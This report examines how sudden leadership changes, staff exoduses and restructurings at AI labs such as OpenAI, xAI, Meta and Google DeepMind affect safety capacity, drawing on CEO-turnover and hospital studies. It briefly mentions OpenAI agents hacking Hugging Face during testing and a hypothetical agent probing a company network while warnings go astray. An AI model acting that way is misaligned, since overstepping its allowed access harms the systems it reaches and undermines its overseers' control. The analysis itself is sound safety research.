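# Organisational shocks inside AI labs and their effect on safety

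## What counts as an organisational shock

An organisational shock is a sudden, large change in who leads, staffs or owns an organisation, or in how it is structured. An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI are among the best known. AI labs have had many shocks. One dismissed its chief executive and took him back within days, another lost half its founders in under three years, and several have merged, split or rearranged the teams that work on safety. This report is about whether such shocks make the labs' work more dangerous, and if so, how.

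Safety staff at a lab do roughly four things. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers. They set the conditions a model must meet before release. They watch how models behave inside the company, where employees often use a model well before the public does. They also investigate when something goes wrong. Their test results can delay a product. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed its next model in early August 2026 after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what the company calls a critical threshold. OpenAI has not said who made that decision, and outsiders can seldom tell how much power a lab's safety staff really have.

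### Four kinds of shock

The removal of a leader is the easiest kind of organisational shock to recognise. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Pressure from investors and employees led to his return days later (Fortune, 2024).

In an exodus, many people, or a few who are hard to replace, leave within a short time. According to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026), six of xAI's 12 founders had left by 11 February 2026, five of them within the previous year. When the people who leave found a rival lab together, as the former OpenAI staff who started Anthropic did, the event is a split.

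Restructuring covers mergers, changes of legal form (such as a non-profit becoming a company), and breaking up or moving teams. In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one executive, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*.

Real events tend to combine several kinds of shock. On 5 August 2026 Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of daily operations, reports to the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and does not hold a chief executive's title. At the same time Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three well-known colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate machine learning research. These changes came on top of departures to OpenAI and Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from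 Google DeepMind CEO role*. Together they were a change of leader, a restructuring and arguably an exodus. It is harder to say whether they were also a split, because Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will supply its computing power, and companies don't usually support a rival in this way.

Anyone counting shocks has to decide whether a week like that is one event or three. Counting one event per cause seems sensible, but companies rarely publish the causes.

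### Turnover, drift and accidents

An organisational shock changes the posts themselves, or empties so many at once that the lab cannot fill them fast enough. In ordinary turnover, a successor takes over the same job, has the same authority and reports to the same people. Ordinary turnover can still be high, because a fast-growing company in an industry that pays heavily for talent will lose more people than most. At least 12 senior executives left OpenAI in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*, so about one such departure a month was normal there.

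Drift is the slow erosion of safety practice with no single event to mark it. Researchers who study industrial disasters have long worried about it. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this research to AI and trace drift partly to neglected upkeep, meaning that staff stop following procedures that have come to seem unnecessary. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the related idea of the "normalisation of deviance" in a study of the 1986 Challenger space shuttle explosion. People who repeatedly see a warning sign with no disaster following come to treat the sign as acceptable.

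Drift matters here mostly as a rival explanation for incidents that follow a shock. Suppose a lab breaks up a safety team and has a serious incident a year later. The reorganisation may have caused the incident, but the lab may equally have been cutting corners for three years, with the reorganisation as one more symptom. News reports cover dismissals but usually miss tests that engineers quietly stop running, so a history based on them will find too many shocks and too little drift. Shocks and drift can also lead to each other, for instance when a new manager waives a check in a hurry and nobody brings it back.

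A technical accident is a failure of a model or of the computer systems around it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during internal testing. An accident can set off a shock if managers respond by dismissing people or reorganising, and it can also follow one. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, left a few weeks before the company confirmed the attack (Forlini, *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, 2026). From those dates alone, nobody can tell whether his departure weakened oversight of the agents, whether trouble already known inside the company hastened his departure, or whether the departure and the attack were unrelated.

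### Safety capacity and safety outcomes

A lab's safety capacity consists of the people, knowledge, computing power, authority and flow of information it can use to find and stop danger. Computing power is included because safety tests need the same scarce chips as training new models. Authority means that someone can delay a release and enforce the delay. Information flows well when an engineer's worry reaches someone who can act on it.

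A safety outcome is what happens in the end, such as an incident, a near miss, or a release that the lab delays or stops.

Safety engineers make a similar distinction between hazards and losses. Kroll and colleagues explain that a hazard is a condition that can lead to an accident but has not yet done so. A lab with depleted safety capacity is in a hazardous condition, and it can remain so for a long time before an accident happens.

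For example, suppose one lab has a 2% chance of a serious incident each year, and a shock has doubled that chance to 4% at another. The first lab has about a 90% chance of going five years with no serious incident, and the second has about an 82% chance. An observer who sees a lab go five years without one therefore learns almost nothing about which lab it is, even though the second is twice as dangerous.

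The people who make up a lab's safety capacity also produce much of the record of outcomes. Most near misses come to light because somebody was looking. If a lab loses half the staff who monitor its models, it may well record fewer incidents and look safer on paper, while a lab that doubles its monitoring may look worse for a while.

Good test scores do not solve the problem. Kroll and colleagues stress that accidents can happen even when every component works to its specification, because the danger lies in how the parts, including the people, interact. A model can pass every test a lab still runs, but the person who would have thought of another test may have left.

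So a study of shocks has to measure safety capacity directly rather than only wait for outcomes. Staff are easy to count, but a count can miss a loss of authority, which is harder to measure. A lab can keep the same number of safety researchers after all of them have lost the power to stop a release.

### Hard cases

A change should count as an organisational shock based only on how sudden and how large it was for the organisation. If we called a change a shock when it seemed to damage safety and a reshuffle when it did not, "shocks harm safety" would be true by definition, so we could not test it.

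**One executive leaves through illness.** Fidji Simo was effectively OpenAI's second-in-command and ran its product and business sides. On 9 July 2026 Simo announced a move to a part-time advisory role after a long medical leave for a chronic neuroimmune condition, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave* (2026). This was turnover at a very high level, but the handover was gradual. Simo had been on leave since April, when Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took over product strategy, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI's number two job*. Existing executives were to divide the remaining duties. If there was a sudden disruption, it came in April, when the leave began.

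Illness is also a useful case because it seems unrelated to competition between labs, though even that is not quite certain. Greg Yang, a founder of xAI, left in January 2026 with Lyme disease and said that intense work had brought out the symptoms, according to a headline on *xAI*, the Chinese news site DoNews' running page on the company.

**A dozen executives leave one by one over a year.** By mid-August 2026, twelve executives had left OpenAI since January, according to a Business Insider count that The Next Web cites. This is weaker evidence of a steep rise from 2025, when at least twelve left in the whole year, than it seems. If departures came at random at an average of one a month, twelve or more would fall within a period of seven and a half months about 8% of the time. The two counts may also use different definitions of an executive.

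The timing of the departures is more informative than the total. Forlini's list has three in April and one in June. Five were then reported between early July and mid-August: Simo, Heidecke, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, the former chief operating officer Brad Lightcap and the chief revenue officer Denise Dresser. Losing five senior people in about six weeks counts as an exodus under any reasonable reading of "a short time", even though each departure alone might look like ordinary turnover.

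Their reasons had little in common. Simo was ill and Lightcap wanted to start something new, while Brockman presented the latest changes as a shift in corporate focus, as Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported. The reasons hardly matter when studying the effects of an exodus, since five posts are empty either way, but they matter a great deal when studying its causes. An analyst who wants to blame competition cannot group Simo with somebody whom a rival hired away.

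**A team's work moves elsewhere and nobody loses a job.** In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team and moved its seven members to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team's task had been to promote the company's stated mission, that artificial general intelligence should benefit all of humanity. This counts as a small restructuring because a unit with its own task and leader ceased to exist, even though its members were a very small share of OpenAI's staff and all of them stayed. OpenAI later spread the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, across other teams, but it denies having disbanded Preparedness.

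Headcount doesn't capture what changes when a lab splits up a central safety team and moves its members into other groups. Before the move, one group could see a whole problem and was responsible for it. Afterwards, several groups each see and answer for only part of it. This may harm safety, but it may also help, because colleagues can file warnings with a central team and then forget them, while specialists who work beside the engineers may catch more problems. Calling the event a shock rightly leaves open whether it helped or harmed safety.

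Companies sometimes break up a role before the person holding it leaves. When OpenAI's data centre chief left around the start of September 2026, the company had already divided most of the role among three other executives, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. That restructuring was a larger change than the resignation that made the news.

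A change of owner counts as a shock even if all the staff stay, because a new owner can replace the leadership, redirect the money and overrule a decision to hold back a model. The size of the shock depends on whether control passes to somebody new. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026, as Gerut reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (2026). This was an enormous change in formal ownership, but Musk ran xAI both before and after the deal.

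Two founders also left the following week, and on 11 February Musk reorganised the company into four areas: the Grok chatbot, coding, video, and a software venture run by AI agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," Musk told employees, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). None of the four areas was a safety group, although any of them could include safety staff. By the end of March, if DoNews' headlines are right, all eleven of Musk's fellow founders had left. Four of them had gone before the merger, so it may have sped up departures that were already under way. Cases in which only the ownership changes are hard to find among AI labs.

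### Three claims

The first claim is that competition causes shocks, because labs racing to build general AI poach each other's staff, quarrel over how fast to go and reorganise in a hurry. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists the AI race and organisational failure as separate sources of danger. If the claim is right, the race makes organisational failure more likely. But AI labs are also young, rich and growing fast, and companies like that might be turbulent even without rivals.

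The second claim is that shocks change safety. They can improve it by removing a reckless leader or forcing a lab to fix something it had ignored, or make it worse, as people usually assume, by driving out experienced people or frightening those who remain. Changes in outcomes appear long after changes in capacity, so most of the evidence on this claim will have to concern capacity.

Third, early shocks differ from late ones. A quarrel among thirty founders might permanently set a lab's habits. The same quarrel ten years later, in a company with thousands of staff and powerful models already in use, might do more damage and yield fewer lessons. But an older lab may also have rules and deputies that help it survive an upheaval that would have destroyed a younger one.

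## Does competition make shocks more likely?

The argument that competition causes shocks has four premises: rivalry makes quarrels over speed and caution more serious, makes leaving easy and well paid for staff, makes labs depend on investors, and keeps labs reorganising by shortening the time between releases. Each premise describes a separate way competition could cause shocks, so if even one is true and the effect is strong, a lab with close rivals should have more shocks than the same lab without them.

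Nobody can observe the same lab without competitors, so the evidence comes from people who left labs and said why, from news reports about particular reorganisations, and from studies of other industries in which competition rose suddenly.

### Premise 1: rivalry raises the stakes of disagreement

Suppose some researchers want three more months to test a model. At a lab with no rivals, the delay costs three months of income. If a rival is about to release something similar, the lab may also lose customers, the next round of investment and its lead. The researchers may be more worried too, because they expect the rival to hurry as well. Both sides then have more to lose, so a compromise is harder to reach and the dispute is more likely to end in a resignation or a dismissal.

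At least one researcher has publicly resigned over the race between labs. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in 2026 rather than contribute to what Coxon saw as a contest with OpenAI to build systems that people may be unable to control, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. Within days, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer.

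But Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, and did not announce a resignation. Coxon and Hubinger worked at the same lab and held much the same view of the danger, so that view alone doesn't explain why Coxon left.

Competition between labs might even reduce some conflicts within them. Axios describes executives and researchers who think no lab can safely slow down alone and who want governments or other outsiders to impose restraint on everyone. If a lab's staff all believe this, they have less to fight about. At a lab with no rivals, cautious staff might fight harder for a delay because they could correctly say that nobody would overtake the lab.

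A single resignation isn't a shock. To show that competition makes shocks more likely, we need cases where a quarrel about speed made a whole group leave or a board remove someone. People often cite Altman's dismissal in 2023, but its causes are still disputed.

### Premise 2: rivals bid for the same few people

Few people have led the training of a very large model, and every lab wants to hire them. Luke Metz, for example, changed employers three times in about two years. Metz left OpenAI in 2024 for Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) names Metz as one of the start-up's founders. Metz returned to OpenAI early in 2026 and moved to Meta that August, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*.

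Meta has been hiring heavily since 2025, when it paid billions of dollars in a deal with the data company Scale AI. Under the deal, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to lead its AI work. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) traces the resulting unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs, to a single phone call. A rich company that is behind can evidently build a new lab quickly by paying to hire people from other companies.

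Competitors usually poach one person at a time, which is ordinary turnover. But poaching can lead to a mass departure because outside offers make leaving easier for everyone at once. After a failed launch or a change of boss, people who might otherwise have grumbled and stayed may all resign in the same month if they each have several offers. Close colleagues also tend to follow one another, since each is less productive without the others. Famous researchers can also leave by raising money to found a company, which is studied separately in the research literature on spin-offs.

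Competition could also prevent some shocks, because someone who loses an argument about safety can take a job at another lab instead of staying to organise a revolt. *"Code Red" memo triggers strategic reorganization at OpenAI* (Gülen, 2026) reports that Andrea Vallone, who led OpenAI's research on how ChatGPT should respond to users in mental distress, joined Anthropic. Nothing suggests that the move set off an upheaval at OpenAI. Labs that regularly lose senior people may also get better at replacing them. Competition is therefore a good reason to expect more turnover, but a weaker reason to expect more shocks.

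### Premise 3: the need for capital gives investors leverage

OpenAI's "code red" is the best example of a lab changing course because of rivals. In December 2025 Altman sent staff a "code red" memo directing them to improve ChatGPT. Google's Gemini 3 model had just won wide praise, and Anthropic was gaining business customers. Gülen, relaying a Financial Times report based on accounts from ten current and former employees, writes that OpenAI then moved resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. It refused or cut back funding requests from researchers working on anything other than language models and gave few resources to the teams behind the video generator Sora and the image generator DALL-E, and several projects ended.

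Investors added to the pressure on OpenAI by expecting revenue to match its valuation. The company was also preparing to go public, if possible before Anthropic. In that sense, the labs were competing for capital as well as users.

The report linked departures to this change, but that connection is less clear. Jerry Tworek, a vice-president who had led the development of OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, left in January 2026 after nearly seven years to pursue "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". That reason fits the report's explanation well. The economist Tom Cunningham, who complained of a growing tension between rigorous analysis and promoting the company, left in September 2025, three months before the memo. The code red can't have caused that departure, though a longer drift towards products might have. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, denied that the company had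 given up on long-term research and argued that putting research into products makes the science faster and more rigorous.

Investors can also shape a lab through contracts. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) discuss leaked documents in which OpenAI and its investor Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could declare it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI) only once its technology had generated $100 billion in profits. The threshold mattered because Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's work did not extend to AGI. Fletcher and Khan argue that such a threshold can reward both companies for postponing the declaration or keeping it vague. A lab that accepts terms like these has to renegotiate them whenever it wants a new legal form, and each renegotiation can cause a shock.

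Pressure from investors is probably only one of several ways in which competition affects a lab through its finances. Meta and Google can pay for much of their AI work from advertising profits, yet both have reorganised it. Meta plans to spend over $600 billion in the United States over three years, according to MediaPost, and Witman reports that its finance chief warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms". The size of the bets may be enough to make managers restless, even without pressure from outside investors. A lab without rivals would also need huge sums, but it could spend them more slowly.

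### Premise 4: shorter release cycles force repeated reorganisation

Companies arrange their teams around products, so the arrangement soon goes out of date if the products change every few months. Musk explicitly linked xAI's February 2026 reorganisation to competition with rivals, telling staff, "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader," according to Bloomberg. A month later he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and would be rebuilt from the foundations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). In November, in the third upheaval in ten months, SpaceX's AI group laid off about 60 people, most of the team that had worked on its image and video tool, Grok Imagine, according to The Information's *Elon Musk's AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. A July 2026 memo at OpenAI also linked a reorganisation to shorter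 release cycles.

A tight schedule can also keep an organisation stable, because reorganising takes weeks that nobody wants to lose just before a launch. The researcher Andrew Tulloch put off leaving Meta until the company had launched Muse, its new family of open models and an assistant, as Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*. If many people do this, frequent launches will not change how many leave in a year, but the departures will cluster after each launch and look much more like an exodus.

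Some reorganisations depend on the technology more than on rivals. In August 2026 Meta reportedly gave up a plan to restructure around AI, which would have cost thousands of jobs, because the AI wasn't good enough (Shanklin, 2026, *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*). A company with no competitors might make and drop the same plan. Musk said xAI was being rebuilt because it had been badly designed, which can happen in any market.

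### The case against

A rival that seems about to win can unite people who would otherwise argue about priorities. Musk apparently tried to use rivalry this way in August 2026, in his first speech to the staff of Cursor, a maker of coding tools that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. According to five anonymous insiders cited in *Not 'Used to Losing'* (Pearl, 2026), Musk admitted that xAI had "fallen behind" and told the new staff that they were the way to catch up. The speech may have worked on them, though rivalry had not held xAI's founders together.

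Pay can also discourage people from leaving. Labs give staff much of their pay in shares that vest, meaning that employees come to own them gradually, often over four years. Anyone who leaves early gives up the unvested shares. If the AI race doubles a lab's value, an engineer with $2 million in unvested shares then has $4 million to lose by leaving. Competition can therefore make staying more valuable even as it brings better outside offers. A rich rival can compensate one star for lost shares, but compensating a whole team costs far more. Staff have less reason to stay once their shares have vested and they can sell them.

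The objection that shocks come from the companies' youth rather than from competition is harder to answer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, describes frontier AI as a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups and a tendency to overconfidence. A company that doubles its staff in a year has to reorganise to function, and founders who worked well together in a team of twelve may be poor managers of a thousand. But Trout also describes the industry as locked in an existential race for market share. Because AI start-ups are both young and competing, a list of their upheavals can't show which factor is responsible. Separating the two would require a comparison with start-ups that grew as fast without a race, and it is hard to think of any.

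Meta is an old company, but its AI work has also had plenty of upheaval, which is weak evidence that the youth of AI labs is not the whole explanation for their shocks. However, the unit that Wang runs is new and may have a start-up's problems.

### What happened in other industries

Economists have spent decades studying a narrower question, whether companies replace their chief executives more often when competition is stronger. DeFond and Park (1999), in *The effect of competition on CEO turnover*, found that they do. They argue that a board judges its chief executive partly by comparison with rivals, so having many close rivals helps it tell whether bad results come from a bad manager or a bad year for everyone. This makes unfit managers easier to identify.

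DeFond and Park measured competition with a version of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index that covered only firms listed on the stock market, and this was the weak point of their study. The index adds up the squares of firms' market shares, so a high number means a few firms dominate. *The Limitations of Industry Concentration Measures Constructed with Compustat Data* (Ali, Klasa and Yeung, 2009) compared such figures with census figures that include private firms and found a correlation of only 13%. The listed-firm index also partly reflects whether an industry is in decline. With the census figures, the link between competition and turnover disappeared.

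Newspapers are a cleaner case because it is easy to see who competes with whom. *Management Turnover and Product Market Competition* (Fee and Hadlock, 2000) covers newspapers in 50 large American cities from 1950 to 1993. Managers changed more often in cities with competing newspapers than in cities with a monopoly, and more often the further a newspaper trailed its rival in market share. Fee and Hadlock think the danger of closure best explains this. But the second finding may partly reflect bad management, which would make a newspaper both fall behind and replace its managers.

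*Product Market Competition Shocks, Firm Performance, and Forced CEO Turnover* (Dasgupta, Li and Wang, 2017) has the strongest design. It uses large cuts in US import tariffs, which suddenly expose domestic firms to cheaper foreign goods. No single firm decides when a tariff falls, so a cut is close to an experiment. A cut counted as large if it was more than three times the typical cut in that industry, and 61 of the 93 manufacturing industries studied had at least one. For the years 1993 to 2005, Dasgupta and colleagues compared how CEO dismissals changed at firms hit by a large cut and at firms that were not. They left out exporters, which might gain from the same trade deals.

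In an average year, boards forced out 4.6% of chief executives. In the three years after a large tariff cut, the rate rose by 2.0 percentage points, or 43%. When the researchers also allowed for board size and independence, which shrank the sample by about 30%, the increase was 1.2 points, or 26%. The effect disappeared when they assigned tariff cuts to random years as a check.

The extra dismissals came mainly from firms with weak governance, such as those with few independent directors or rules that protect managers from shareholders. The dismissal rate at these firms rose by about three percentage points. Well-governed firms mostly kept their chief executives and increased their incentive pay. A later study, *Disturbing the Quiet Life* (2024), likewise found that competition goes with stronger bonus incentives, harder annual targets and more weight on long-term performance. A board under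 pressure from rivals, including an AI lab's board, can therefore change the chief executive's contract rather than dismiss them.

Second, the effect was no longer statistically significant after the third year. Dismissals seem to have risen temporarily while firms adapted, rather than permanently. The effect was also stronger in industries that had been less competitive, so a sudden increase in competition seems to have mattered more than a high level of it.

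Studies of other sudden changes also suggest that competition increases chief executive turnover. *Firm Competition and CEO Turnover* (2018) reports that American freight railways changed chief executives more often after a 1980 law deregulated them. *How increased competition from tariffs affects CEO turnover within domestic firms*, a university news item from UCCS, describes a second tariff study, of 910 companies in 114 manufacturing industries from 1992 to 2012. It reports a 3.8% increase in chief executive changes, forced or voluntary. The effect is large if that means 3.8 percentage points, but negligible if it means a relative rise.

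The studies agree much less on why this happens. If competition makes boards judge managers more strictly, more managers should lose their jobs over bad results. Dasgupta and colleagues did find that the link between poor performance and dismissal grew about 27% stronger after a tariff cut. Fee and Hadlock found no such difference between competitive and monopoly cities. On the railways, performance affected turnover only while regulation lasted, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

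Competition probably raises the turnover of chief executives, by roughly a quarter to a half in the best study. That finding may not apply to AI labs. Tariff cuts shrank whole industries' sales, investment and cash, whereas OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. A manufacturer threatened with bankruptcy looks for someone who can cut costs, but high costs are seldom an AI lab's main problem. None of these studies measures exoduses, splits or broken-up teams, which are the shocks that worry people most at AI labs.

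### The record at AI labs

The table lists a selection of ten well-reported changes at AI labs since 2023, excluding OpenAI's crises of 2023 and 2026. Some are too small to count as shocks under most definitions.

| Date | Lab | What happened | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Google | Google merges its Brain team with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind | Merger |
| June 2025 | Meta | Wang arrives from Scale AI to lead Meta's AI work, and a hiring drive follows (Fried) | New leader |
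| December 2025 | OpenAI | "Code red" moves resources to ChatGPT; reports of departures follow in February 2026 (Gülen) | Restructuring |
| Early 2026 | Thinking Machines | Co-founder Luke Metz returns to OpenAI (Fried) | One departure |
| February 2026 | xAI | SpaceX buys the company, and Musk reorganises it into four areas (Bloomberg) | Sale and restructuring |
| March 2026 | xAI | The last of Musk's eleven co-founders leave | Exodus |
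| June 2026 | Meta | The product head of "AI for Work" leaves | One departure |
| August 2026 | Google DeepMind | Hassabis gives up the post of chief executive; Jeff Dean leaves with three colleagues | New leader and departures |
| September 2026 | Meta | Andrew Tulloch leaves (Albergotti) | One departure |
| November 2026 | xAI (SpaceX) | About 60 people on Grok Imagine lose their jobs (The Information) | Restructuring |

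Departures among xAI's co-founders sped up towards the end, with the last five leaving in under seven weeks. Manuel Kroiss, one of the last two, had led pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). The June departure from Meta involved only one executive, Emily Dalton Smith. She had been at the company since 2015 and had led the "AI for Work" project for only a few months, according to The News International's *Meta's top AI product executive is leaving the company* (2026).

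Nine of the ten events date from June 2025 or later. Labs were already competing hard in 2023 and 2024, so competition alone doesn't explain the timing. Perhaps competition intensified, or journalists began to report every departure. Based on the tariff study, we would expect a burst of upheaval in the three years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, followed by calm. The table shows nearly the reverse. Each strong new model may act like another tariff cut and start a new period of upheaval, but allowing for that makes the theory much harder to refute.

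### Similar rivals, different turbulence

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI compete for many of the same researchers and customers, but their histories differ, so rivalry alone doesn't determine how often shocks happen. xAI lost every founder except Musk. Anthropic has had no publicly known dismissal of its chief executive or exodus of its founders, although Coxon's resignation shows that people do leave it because of the race.

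A lab's position in the race might explain the difference. The newspapers that changed managers most were those furthest behind, and xAI, by Musk's reported account, had fallen behind. Meta went on its hiring drive to catch up, and OpenAI declared its code red when rivals were catching up with it. Google DeepMind fits less well, since it changed its leader only eight months after Gemini 3 had alarmed OpenAI. Shocks may also cause labs to fall behind, since a lab that loses the person in charge of pretraining is likely to do so.

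Control of the company is another possible explanation. Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, each control their companies, so no board is likely to dismiss either of them however badly the race goes. Competitive pressure then leads to reorganisations, layoffs and the departure of deputies instead. OpenAI's board had the power to remove its chief executive and used it in 2023. On this view, the kind of shock a lab has depends on both rivalry and governance, and a study that counted only dismissed chief executives would miss most of the turbulence at xAI and Meta.

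The founders may also matter. Anthropic's founders had already worked together and left OpenAI together, whereas Musk recruited xAI's co-founders. Five labs are too few to establish which of at least three plausible explanations is right, but the comparison does show that strong competition doesn't make turmoil inevitable.

### How many shocks would settle the question?

The shock rate is the expected number of shocks per lab per year. Suppose shocks arrive independently of one another, at a steady average rate *r*. The chance of at least one shock in *T* years is then 1 − e^(−*rT*). At a hypothetical rate of 0.2 a year, or one shock every five years on average, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − e^(−1), about 63%. If competition doubled that hypothetical rate to 0.4, the chance would be 1 − e^(−2), about 86%.

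Most labs would have a shock within five years whether or not competition doubled their risk, so a shock at one lab is weak evidence that it did.

Pooling several labs helps. Five labs over five years make 25 lab-years, with five expected shocks at the lower rate and ten at the higher. If the true rate were 0.2, ten or more shocks would occur only about 3% of the time, so a count of ten would be fairly good evidence of a higher rate. But the test would often miss a real increase. If competition had doubled the rate, the count would reach ten only about 54% of the time. If competition had raised the rate by 43%, as tariff cuts raised dismissals in the main estimate, the count would reach ten less than a fifth of the time. Dasgupta and colleagues could detect an effect of that size because their source data covered about 1,500 firms a year, whereas there are only a handful of AI labs.

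The assumption of independence is also doubtful, since a dismissal can lead to resignations, which can lead to a reorganisation. Suppose shocks always come in pairs, with the average still at 0.2 recorded shocks a year. Ten recorded shocks would then be five separate episodes, compared with an expected 2.5, and chance alone would produce at least that many about 11% of the time instead of 3%.

The definition of a shock affects the rate even more than the statistics do. The table lists ten events at five labs. With Anthropic added as a sixth lab that had none, the labs have about 20 lab-years since the start of 2023. If only mergers, sales and new leaders count, there were four shocks, or 0.2 per lab-year. Adding the exodus and the other restructurings gives seven, or 0.35, and adding the single departures gives ten, or 0.5. Depending on the definition, the rate can be as low as the calm one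 in the example or higher than the turbulent one. None of these figures is a real estimate, because the table is a selection of events and omits OpenAI's two crises.

Even in much better data, the rate depends on which departures are counted. In the tariff study, 4.6% of chief executives were forced out in an average year. Including those who moved to a smaller firm for less pay raises the figure to 8.5%, and counting all changes except those due to takeovers, bankruptcies and delistings raises it to 14.1%. The choice of definition can therefore triple the rate, while a large tariff cut raised it by less than half.

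In their tariff study, Dasgupta and colleagues count a change of chief executive only if the person in the post one year no longer holds it the next. Altman's dismissal, the most famous shock in the industry, would not count because he was back within days. If the labs have had no other forced dismissals, they have had none by this definition in about 20 lab-years, which would happen about 39% of the time at the ordinary rate of 4.6% a year. AI labs therefore look no more turbulent than American manufacturers by the only definition with a solid baseline. They do look turbulent if one counts exoduses and reorganisations, but none of the studies of other industries gives a baseline for those.

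## How a shock can weaken or strengthen safety

A shock at an AI lab, whatever its cause, affects safety only if it changes how people there do their work. It could do harm by taking away knowledge, authority or honest warnings. It could also help by making people pay attention again, removing an obstructive manager, slowing the work down or putting informed critics outside the lab. There are too few AI labs to test most of these ideas there, but researchers have tested several in hospitals, power stations, factories and drug companies.

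### Knowledge that only a few people hold

Suppose a lab tests each new model for the ability to help make a biological weapon. One engineer knows that the test misses dangerous answers in an unusual format and checks those by hand, but has never written this down. The engineer leaves in an exodus. A successor sees that the next model has passed the test, and the lab releases it. Nobody has broken a rule, and nothing looks wrong until someone misuses the model. In ordinary turnover, a colleague might have learned about the manual check in time, but in an exodus that colleague may leave in the same month.

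American teaching hospitals go through something similar each July, when a large group of junior doctors finish their training and leave, and a similar number of beginners replace them. Doctors fear that this harms patients, and call the harm the "July effect". Huckman and Barro (2005), in *Cohort Turnover and Productivity*, studied about 700 hospitals a year from 1993 to 2001. They compared teaching hospitals with non-teaching hospitals, which have no July changeover, to separate the effect of the changeover from that of the summer. At the average major teaching hospital, deaths rose by about 4% in July and August, after allowing for how ill the patients were. Patients also stayed longer.

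Later research makes the harm look smaller. *Reassessing the July Effect*, by Zogg, Metcalfe and colleagues, collected 113 studies from three decades, and 92 of them found no effect. That count overstates the case against the effect, because a small study will usually miss a 4% rise. For example, *A nationwide retrospective study of the July effect* covers patients with bleeding in the upper gut, and its result is consistent with anything from a 14% fall in the odds of death to a 40% rise.

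Zogg and colleagues pooled the 49 studies with usable figures on deaths and found that the odds of death were 1% higher early in the academic year, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% lower to 5% higher. That range includes Huckman and Barro's 4%, but it makes a large average increase in deaths very unlikely.

Supervision is a likely reason that replacing so many doctors at once does so little damage. The hospitals that relied most heavily on trainees had no significant rise in deaths, and Huckman and Barro looked at closer supervision as one explanation. It probably also helps that everyone knows the date years ahead, the senior doctors stay, and the new arrivals have learned much the same medicine as the people they replace.

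The hospital studies show that an organisation can survive a mass loss of experience if it prepares and keeps its senior staff. They give much less reassurance about an AI lab that does neither. An exodus from a lab usually comes without notice, and the supervisors may be the ones who leave. Their knowledge of how a particular model misbehaves may not exist anywhere else.

### Authority, lost messages and silence

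A safety team can lose authority even when its formal powers stay the same. Suppose the head of safety, who has stopped two releases in the past, leaves. The successor has the same powers but has never won an argument with the head of products. Before the next launch, the successor asks for two more weeks of testing, the head of products appeals to the chief executive, and the launch goes ahead. The safety staff conclude that objecting is pointless and object less often. After a few launches, the team no longer delays anything.

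Warnings can also fail to reach someone who could act on them. For example, an engineer may see an AI agent probing the company's network and report it to the person who used to handle such reports. If a reorganisation has moved that person to other work, and three teams each assume that one of the others has taken over, the agent can keep running despite the engineer's report.

A chilling effect occurs when staff keep quiet about problems because the company has punished others for speaking up, or seems to have. Colleagues of a dismissed researcher seldom know the full reasons. If they suspect the company dismissed the researcher for raising a problem, they will be more careful about raising one themselves, even if the dismissal was justified. This worry arose when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026.

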